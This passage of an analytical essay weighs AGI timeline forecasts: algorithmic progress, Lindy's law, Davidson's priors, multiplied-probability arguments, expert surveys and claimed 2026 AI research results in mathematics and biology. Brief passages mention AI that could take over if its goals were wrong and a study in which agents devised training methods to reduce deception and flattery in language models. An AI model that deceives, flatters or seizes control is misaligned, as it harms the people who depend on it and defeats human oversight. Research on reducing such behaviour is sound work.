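These results are less certain for the largest models. Nobody has trained an LSTM with as much computation as a frontier model uses, so the gap at that scale is extrapolated from small models. Still, the experiments test particular inventions directly, while Ho and colleagues had to infer the transformer's contribution from published models that differed in many other ways. The experiments also contradict the common assumption that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale.

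The disagreement matters because a few large inventions can also produce a smooth line. Suppose that a new design's advantage over the old one grows with training computation C as

advantage = (C / C₀)^γ

where C₀ is the scale at which the two designs are equally good. If γ is 0.25 and developers use four times as much computation each year, the advantage grows by a factor of 1.41 a year. A statistician would record steady algorithmic progress of 41% a year, although nobody had invented anything since the new design. (These values are only an illustration.)

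If algorithmic progress comes from many small gains, it should continue as long as researchers keep working, even if budgets stop growing. If it comes mainly from the transformer's advantage, which grows with the amount of computing used, it will slow when growth in computing slows. Forecasters who multiply the trends in computing and algorithms to get effective compute would then be wrong about both. They would also have very few past inventions to help them judge how much the next one will add.

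### Can a smooth line always be found afterwards?

Sceptics of trend arguments suspect that enough hindsight can make any history look smooth. A reader of Sempere's survey complained that if you search enough archives and try enough variables, even the Industrial Revolution becomes continuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world output over 10,000 years roughly fits a single accelerating curve, yet on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution seems sudden.

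The same freedom helps people who want to find a jump. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argued that by choosing the technology, the period and the measure, you can find any pattern you like. The data from AI Impacts largely bear this out:

| Invention | Comparison with a large jump | Comparison with little or no jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per unit of weight: about 7,000 years | Cost of explosive power: no clear improvement |
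| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message: 2,085 years | Messages of over about 1,400 words: slower than by ship |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size, if earlier growth was exponential: about 400 years | Size, if earlier growth was hyperbolic: 11 to 13 years |
| Aircraft | Speed of military delivery across the Atlantic, 1919: 351 years | Airspeed records: no jump above ten years until 1956 |

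The choice of measure isn't completely free, however. AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps, yet in 18 of its 38 trends it found none equal to ten or more years of progress. Some measures also matter more than others. A general in 1945 cared about how much destruction one aircraft could carry, so the smoother trend in cost would have mattered little.

Language models present the same difficulty. GPT-3's error in predicting text fell about as much as expected from the trend across earlier models. But readers of Sempere's survey argued over whether GPT-3 was a jump in common sense or in writing code, and nobody had measured these abilities in a way that could settle the argument. Even the Epoch index depends on a choice of scale. Its points come from an assumed curve, and if Epoch stretched the upper end of the scale, the same models would seem to improve faster and faster.

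So the objection defeats the general claim that technology always progresses smoothly, because people who make that claim can pick their measure after they know the answer. It is much weaker against forecasters who choose their measure beforehand. But most of the measures in this debate came after the breakthroughs they cover. Epoch built its index after reasoning models had appeared, and researchers worked out the history of algorithmic progress long after the transformer was invented.

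### A fair test in advance

A fair test would first need a fixed measure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven new benchmarks had recently been added to the index. Such additions keep the index useful but can change the scores of older models, so a test would need a frozen version. The test should also measure something people care about directly, such as the share of months-long research projects that AI systems complete without help.

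The two sides would then have to agree on what counts as a new method. They might define it as the method behind the first leading system that doesn't get most of its ability from a transformer trained to predict text. Without a definition, each side could classify a success to suit its own case.

The starting date matters just as much, because a test that began when a new method first succeeded would leave out the years in which nobody had one. The test should begin when the old method stalls, for example when the best score has not risen for a year even though developers have trained models with ten times as much computation. The computation requirement excludes periods like GPT-4's year at the top, when rivals were still catching up. Alexander, who expects only a few months of confusion, would then have to predict a quick recovery, while someone who expects a long search would predict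 several more flat years.

Finally, each side should give probabilities for the score two years after the stall begins. A forecaster who expects growth to resume at the recent pace after a short pause would predict a rise of somewhat less than 28 points, and one who expects a pace like that of models without reasoning would predict less than 12. Yudkowsky's followers would have to put a good deal of probability on two outcomes, almost no change and a rise far above 28 points. If they also spread their probability over everything in between, they would get little credit for predicting a surprise.

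A rough version of this test, applied to the 2024 acceleration, gives extrapolation a mixed result. Extending the earlier pace from April 2024 would have predicted a rise of 16 points in two years, and the actual rise was nearly twice that. The forecast would have been right that progress would continue but would have badly underestimated its speed. This was also an easier test than the proposed one, because developers were still improving transformers and did not have to replace them. The harder test has not started, because the best score has kept rising since GPT-4 lost its lead in early 2024.

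## How many ideas are missing, and how often do they arrive?

Language models haven't stalled, so nobody can yet test what happens after they do. Until then, a forecaster can ask how many ideas AGI still needs and how often researchers come up with ideas of that size. History gives some evidence about the rate but almost none about the number needed.

### The demand for a justification

In a 2025 debate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tried to write out the reasoning of people who are confident that AGI is only a few years away. In his version, they grant that AI systems may do much worse at truly novel tasks than at the many tasks they already do, but believe current research will soon produce systems that succeed at novel tasks too, because the range of tasks AI can do has kept growing. He thought this reasoning left out the step that mattered, and asked, "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??"

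He himself thinks that a strong mind depends on a number of algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search that tested whole organisms over whole lifetimes, and that people have found few of these ideas. Most observers concluded that language models were surprisingly general. He thinks they should also have concluded that holding a conversation takes less general intelligence than everyone had assumed.

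OpenAI moved from pure text prediction to chat models trained with human feedback in November 2022, and to reasoning models in September 2024. The second change persuaded Demski that the leading companies were willing to try another method when returns diminished. He expects further changes of about that size, and expects them to come faster as AI takes over the routine parts of research.

This justifies some of the induction, since it shows that companies can change course quickly. But GPT-3's developers had already named human judgements and reinforcement learning as likely remedies in 2020, so the two changes are better evidence of how fast companies adopt known ideas than of how fast anyone finds new ones.

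A participant named Mateusz raised the objection that fixing known flaws leaves unknown ones, borrowing it from debates about AI safety. In those debates, an optimist can often suggest a fix for each danger a pessimist names, but the pessimist still expects to be killed by one that nobody has named.

Demski answers that researchers working on capabilities can try again. They can because an unnoticed flaw in a research prototype only spoils an experiment, whereas one in a superintelligent system could kill everyone.

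Demski's reply is a good reason to think that unknown flaws won't stop progress, but every retry takes time. If each flaw takes two years to find and fix, five unknown flaws take ten years. The delay therefore depends on how many flaws there are, which the reply leaves open.

They also disagreed about how quickly researchers could find the ideas. Benson-Tilsen thinks the important ones are the sort "you usually get 0 of in your life, 1 if you're lucky". Demski answered that this varies by field. A programmer can often make an ordinary algorithm 10 or 100 times faster by working at it. He expects ideas to come easily where simple improvements remain, related technologies are improving, and people can quickly test ideas. He thinks AI research meets these conditions, and asked why Benson-Tilsen wouldn't use past progress in AI to predict future progress.

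Benson-Tilsen also argued that computers don't contain the necessary ideas by chance, any more than piles of steel happen to be bridges. With no strong evidence that people already have the ideas, he would spread his forecast over a long period. Demski agreed that AGI needs ideas but pointed out that the same reasoning would make bridges seem far off even while engineers were building them.

Benson-Tilsen reports that Demski gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave the companies' current work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by then.

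### Lindy's law

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimates when the next breakthroughs will arrive without relying on any theory of intelligence. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about another T. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so he expects an advance as large as that in about sixteen years.

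The rule follows from a simple assumption. Suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The next advance comes within x years if that share is at least T/(T + x), which has the probability

P(within x years) = x / (T + x)

With T = 9, the chance is 25% within three years, 50% within nine, and 90% within 81. For an advance as large as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should give it a 25% chance of appearing within three to five years. Many people who think language models are enough expect AGI about that soon.

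The result depends heavily on which advance starts the clock. If reasoning models count as such an advance, T is two years and the chance of another within two years is 50%. The rule can also be badly wrong. In 2009, the last landmark on Alexander's list was the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967. Under the rule, deep learning would have had about a 2% chance of arriving in 2010, the year it actually arrived.

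Today may not be a random moment in the wait for advanced AI, either. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that there are probably far more people interested in AI forecasts near the end of the wait than at the beginning. If their number grows exponentially, the typical one lives one doubling time before the end.

Growth in the number of researchers has a similar effect. If research effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, the next three years will contain slightly more research than the past nine, in a ratio of 8 to 7. If discoveries depend on effort instead of time, the chance of a comparable advance within three years rises from 25% to 53%. Alexander thinks this growth more than offsets ideas becoming harder to find, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait.

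Benson-Tilsen disputes this in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He thinks progress is limited by the number of people doing deep, original thinking about intelligence, which has grown only a little. Many new researchers think alike and spend their time scaling up or varying existing methods. When one insight depends on another, adding people hardly speeds up progress. Given the conditions Demski listed, this view is too pessimistic about problems where researchers can test ideas quickly, but it may be right about a more basic change.

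*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives another reason to expect a longer wait. Davidson imagines someone who learns that a building has stood for a month and uses Lindy's law to guess that it will stand for another month. The guess is silly because most buildings last much longer. Davidson thinks Lindy's law usually gives estimates that are too short because it leaves out such background knowledge.

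In a simple version of his model, the corrected chance is

P(within x years) = x / (B + T + x)

where B is the median wait that a forecaster would have expected at the start. Someone in 2017 might have expected seven years, the time between deep learning and the transformer. The chance of another such advance within the next three years is then 16%, and the median wait is 16 years.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would cover only the next big advance. AGI might need several, or the next one might be irrelevant to it.

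### One missing idea or three

Suppose that useful ideas arrive independently at an average rate of λ per year, and that AGI needs k more of them. The chance of having all k within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

The part after the minus sign adds up the chances of getting no ideas, one idea and so on up to k − 1. With one idea every nine years, λ is 1/9, and over ten years λt is 1.11. The chance of getting no ideas in that time is e^(−1.11), or 33%, which leaves 67% for at least one. (Lindy's law gives only 53%, because it allows for the possibility that the true rate is much slower.)

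| Ideas still missing | Chance of having all within 10 years, at one every 9 years | The same, at one every 4.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 89% |
| 2 | 31% | 65% |
| 3 | 10% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 7% |

The number of missing ideas makes the biggest difference. Going from one to three lowers the chance by 57 percentage points at the slower rate, while doubling the rate never raises it by more than 34. Doubling both barely changes the result, since two ideas at the faster rate give 65% and one at the slower rate gives 67%. But forecasters know much less about the number than about the rate. The history of AI can at least suggest that advances like the transformer come along every decade or so, but it can't show whether AGI needs one more or ten.

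The calculation assumes a single stream of discoveries. If separate groups searched for the ideas at the same time, and each search took nine years on average, the chance of finding two ideas within ten years would be 67% × 67%, or 45%. The chance of finding three would be 30%. Parallel searches are possible only if people know what to look for and don't need one idea before they can start on the next. Benson-Tilsen expects many of the insights to depend on earlier ones.

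It also assumes that AGI needs every big idea. If AGI needs only one in three, a needed idea arrives every 27 years on average, and the chance of finding a single missing one within ten years falls from 67% to 31%.

What people count as an idea affects both how often ideas arrive and how many are missing. Demski's two changes of method came 22 months apart. If such changes arrive every two years on average, the chance of getting at least two in five years is 71%, and of at least three 46%. His 60% chance of AGI by 2030 makes sense if AGI needs two or three more advances of that size. Benson-Tilsen has given AGI a 3% to 10% chance within the next 10 to 15 years, which is roughly what the same formula gives for three or four missing ideas as large as the transformer. Since the formula fits both forecasts, Demski and Benson-Tilsen mainly disagree about how big the missing ideas are and how many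 remain.

People may undercount the missing ideas by giving one name to several problems. Benson-Tilsen often hears that AI "just needs" memory, continual learning or self-play. But an AI can have one form of self-play without having the most powerful one. A program that plays board games against itself has a limited version of what children do when they invent games and set themselves new challenges.

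A count of missing ideas can also be too high, because a flaw that seems to need a new idea may disappear with more training, as language models' trouble with common sense largely did. Nobody has a reliable way to tell beforehand which flaws more training will fix.

Benson-Tilsen suggests averaging over different numbers of missing ideas. The waiting time for a fixed number of random arrivals follows an Erlang distribution, so the result is a mixture of Erlang distributions. Someone who thinks that one, two and three missing ideas are equally likely gets a 36% chance of AGI within ten years at the slower rate. If ten years then pass without AGI, the probability that only one idea was missing at the start falls from 33% to 17%, so a long wait is evidence that the problem was harder than it looked.

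### Davidson's isolated forecaster

Another approach is to look at how often people achieve goals as ambitious as AGI, rather than count the missing ideas. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Every year she learns how many researchers and how much computation the field has used, and that nobody has yet built AGI. He asks what chance she should have given in 2021 to AGI arriving by 2036.

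The traditional answer comes from the mathematician Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has always risen before. His rule adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the actual record. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson rejects the rule because of what it would have implied in 1956. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, the field's founders should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. He therefore replaces the 50% with a more reasonable starting probability q. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next m years is

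P = m / (1/q + n + m − 1)

With q = 1/300, n = 64 and m = 16, this comes to 4.2%. Raising q to 1/100 gives 8.9%, and lowering it to 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. The result depends more on q than on anything else in the model.

To choose it, Davidson needed a reference class, a set of past cases from which to take a base rate. He used four:

| Reference class | Implied chance in the first year | Davidson's view of its value |
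|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that changed work and society as much as AGI might | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
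| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. He lowered one estimate to allow for bias in the list, since failed projects are easier to forget. For the third, he reasoned that researchers were pursuing about ten transformative technologies in 2020, but he expected fewer than one to succeed within two decades, and a high value of q would have implied implausibly many successes. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least.

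He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He warned that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. That person could get 1.5% or 8.9% by 2036 from the same history.

Davidson also tried measuring the wait for AGI in research effort or computation instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so a few more years would add a lot to the totals so far. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8% with research effort and 15% with computation. He gave equal weight to each of the three versions and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't exist. His final estimates were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the 2036 figure would fall to 4.6%.

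Davidson also tried treating AGI as a combination of up to 100 independent achievements. Surprisingly, this raised his estimate from 4.2% to 6.9%. He had kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, so adding steps only moved probability from the early decades to later ones. His forecaster also doesn't know how many steps are finished: "For all it knows, only one step remains!" So a long list of requirements is a reason to expect AGI later only if someone knows that many are still unmet.

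A commenter on the version of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* posted on the forum LessWrong called the model useless because the "first trial" at building AGI is not a clear event and has no sensible probability. Another user replied that Davidson had relaxed his assumption about independent trials and found that it made little difference. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the result still depends on q, which rests on loose analogies.

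The model is most useful as a starting point, because it deliberately leaves out the evidence from GPT-3 and its successors. Suppose someone thinks that today's AI systems are ten times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. That would raise the model's 4.6% to about 33%, while a factor of two would raise it to about 9%. Contrary to a common sceptical argument, Davidson also found that decades of failure can't by themselves justify a very low probability, so anyone who gives 1% must have thought from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

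### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, do list the remaining steps. They wrote for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI between about a 10% and a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. Their target is demanding. AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must have deployed it on a large scale. Each probability assumes that the previous steps have succeeded:

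| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new skills faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% |
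| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the paper's ten steps gives 0.4%. Only the first two steps concern missing ideas, and their combined probability is 24%. The other eight account for the rest of the reduction. At one idea every nine years, the chance of finding three within 20 years is 38%, and the chance of finding four is about 19%. The paper's 24% falls between these, so its view of the missing ideas is not extreme.

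Several of those steps matter less for superintelligence, which could outperform large organisations at cognitive work even if it had no robots and cost far more than $25 an hour. Keeping only the two software steps and the five kinds of derailment gives about 9%. This estimate is rough because some probabilities would change if the system were expensive.

The cost estimate also depends on an unusually high estimate of the brain's computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's estimate. They don't rely entirely on this figure, because they think AI could need much less or much more computation than the brain. But they also estimate that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and with Cotra's figure the two would be roughly equal.

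Multiplying a long list of probabilities is controversial. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* takes its main example from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 2% chance, and Trump won. Six stages at 50% each multiply to about 1.6%, so even moderate-looking guesses can produce a very confident answer.

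People tend to give middling probabilities to each stage, so a sceptic can push the final probability as low as they like by adding stages. People also tend not to update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages were passed. If Trump had survived the first three stages, Silver's original reasons for doubt would have looked weaker, and the chance of surviving the fourth should have risen. A list of stages may also leave out other routes to the same outcome.

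The blogger Jeff Kaufman had used the method to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky called his page an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method. But he pointed out that if several things must all happen, the chance that they all do can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, and that writing them down lets other people see which one they dispute.

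Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate the objection and concede that ten multiplied probabilities are "almost fated to produce low odds". They say they made the steps general enough to cover different routes, and adjusted the probabilities of later steps on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. For example, they raised the chance of a huge expansion in chip production, but also the risks of war and regulation.

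The adjustments may still be too small. If AI had learned to do research faster than humans, it could presumably help to design cheaper chips and robots, but the paper forecasts only limited help with hardware because chips are approaching physical limits. Small changes to each step's probability have a large effect on the result. The paper's forecast of 0.4% is equivalent to ten steps at about 58% each, whereas ten steps at 80% would give 11%, and ten at 90% would give 35%. The paper makes a good case that cheap, universal automation requires much more than clever software, but a forecast of 0.4% requires more accuracy about each step than anyone is likely to have.

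### What experts say

Many AI researchers doubt that present methods will be enough to reach AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by its panel on the future of AI research, along with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely.

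The survey question was about scaling, not dates, though people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away. Someone who thinks AGI needs one more idea, and expects that idea next year, would also answer "unlikely". So might someone who expects AGI from additions already under way, depending on what they count as a current approach. The survey supports the claim that at least one idea is missing, but doesn't show how many.

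Respondents to the AI Impacts survey did give dates. The latest edition that Sarma and colleagues cite appeared in a journal in 2025, but its 2,778 respondents answered in 2023, before reasoning models. All had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. Their median date was 2047 for when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 2116 for full automation of every occupation.

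A gap of 69 years is hard to explain, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. More likely, many respondents hadn't worked out a consistent view.

The way a question is framed can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same, according to Sarma and colleagues. For example, the survey asked some people for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of reaching the goal, and others for the probability that machines would reach it by a given year.

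Different definitions explain part of the disagreement between such surveys and people like Demski. But Sarma and colleagues report that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Demski says his own median forecast for superintelligence has been decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo.

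### Broad timelines

Given this disagreement, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks forecasts should be broad rather than short or long. He argues that too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and that no one person can properly weigh their insights from different fields. He also points out that the best-known forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050.

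Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% range is 3 to 100 years away. He objects to summing up such a forecast in a single year, because most people would take "four years" to mean between three and five. He also warns officials against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever date suits them.

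Disagreement among forecasters is an imperfect guide to how broad a forecast should be. Many of them know one another and read the same essays, so ten similar opinions may contain little more information than two. Someone with strong evidence could also reasonably be more confident than the group. But uncertainty about the missing ideas supports a similarly broad forecast. If one, two and three missing ideas are equally likely, and one arrives every nine years on average, the median wait for the last of them is between 14 and 15 years, and the 80% range runs from about three years to 38. This calculation assumes that the rate is known exactly and that no more than three ideas are missing. Allowing for error in either assumption would widen the range.

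## Can present systems originate new research ideas?

Estimates of how often missing ideas arrive rest on the record of human researchers. If present AI systems can have such ideas themselves, the wait may be much shorter, and a paradigm shift that nobody can yet describe is less of an obstacle. AI companies claimed hundreds of discoveries in the second half of 2026. These took very different amounts of originality, so it helps to separate three achievements:

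- **Solving a posed problem.** Somebody else has already stated the question, as Fermat had for Andrew Wiles.
- **Choosing a fruitful problem.** The researcher decides which question deserves the effort. David Hilbert did this for much of mathematics with his list of 23 problems in 1900.
- **Inventing a concept that changes a field.** Other people start thinking in new terms, as mathematicians did after Évariste Galois studied equations through their symmetries.

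The search for a new AI paradigm could involve all three. Finding a network that reaches the same error with less computation is a problem that has already been stated, and a computer can score the answers. Realising that researchers should reduce something other than that error is much harder to set as a task.

### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Most of the evidence on posed problems comes from mathematics, because a computer can check any proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests systems on questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting from 652 that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

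Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours. The model has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

That is a low score on a very hard set, since Bloom wanted problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. The later figure includes human solutions and has no limit on attempts or spending, so the jump from 3% to 25% doesn't measure progress between two models. But it does show that the score under a fixed budget was well below what AI could achieve.

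### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI's best-known result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f,  with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that it could.

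*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the theorem that, for any positive viscosity, a smooth force limited in space and time can drive a fluid from rest to unbounded speed while its energy stays finite. The theorem addresses the versions of the official prize problem that allow a force. It leaves open the versions with no force (f = 0), which, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), are what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

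International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours and another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. OpenAI started the work on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. They had in fact found similar breakdowns in two other systems of fluid equations. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies.

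Whoever is right, people chose the problem, and they did so when a solution seemed close. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer said everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium Prize problem to be solved. The agents still had to find a solution that no person had found.

Outside researchers Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) later compared OpenAI's 166-page paper with its Lean code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the two don't match. For example, one estimate in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean version takes a different route and needs m + 5. The Lean code therefore supports the theorem but doesn't verify the written argument. They also gave Astra a false proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial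 and asked for a Lean version. Astra corrected the mistake and returned valid Lean code, which shows that such code can exist even when the original argument is wrong. The researchers do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error.

In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), Lei and Ren rewrote the first part of the construction more readably and called OpenAI's work a major advance. A companion paper, *Part II*, followed in November 2026 and covers the step that removes the remaining error. This rewriting is better evidence that the proof contains mathematics people can use than the Lean code is.

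### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, a yield of about 9%. The average result used as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less than the earlier effort by 10,000 agents.

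*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts what was in the release. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Of theaggregate, 42% came with complete Lean certificates, though at the time nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Most of the 372 results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by searching through cases.

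OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A few corrections are normal in difficult mathematics. A bigger worry is that the company had published about half the results without full verification, as Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports.

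One striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros have real part 1/2. The new proof rules out zeros with real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, welcomed the manuscript's Lean certificate but wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs in the release had yet been understood by any human.

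Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes three more results that OpenAI announced on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining the disproof but have warned others not to treat their participation as certification.

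| Claim | Lean proof | Independent examination |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes flows can break down under a smooth force | Public | Lei and Ren rewrote part of the construction; Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper and the Lean code differ |
| The zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | Public | An outsider replicated the Lean check, according to Leech and colleagues |
| The Unique Games Conjecture is true | Public | Experts had only begun to read it on 7 October, according to Aaronson |
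| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Public | Specialists are examining it |
| Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound | Withheld | Five physicists are studying the 1,147-page proof before deciding what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times |

### Alignment research with a score

AI systems have also done well on AI research problems that people set for them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), members of the Anthropic Fellows Program had agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without reducing the model's general ability. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

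Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the agents' best, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results. This is some evidence that the agents' own ideas were good enough. But the researchers had only one attempt, while the agents could optimise their methods against the scores. The result might be different if the researchers had weeks to revise their methods.

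### Choosing what to work on

Most research can't be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. The agents had full access to the web but couldn't look up the answers, because the papers weren't public. They had six days, $3,000 for running the model and extra money for computing. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

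The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. People had posed the main questions, but the agents failed at choosing which hypotheses to pursue and what evidence would settle them.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, it used up its budget in about two days but failed in similar ways.

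Two papers are too few to show much about how often agents succeed. Before the experiment, 12 of the collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true chance for each paper, two independent papers would both fail 49% of the time. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The logs are more informative than the two scores because the same mistakes appeared in every run.

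Anthropic's enzyme discovery looks like a better case of an AI system choosing well. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the finding, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a leading method of gene editing.

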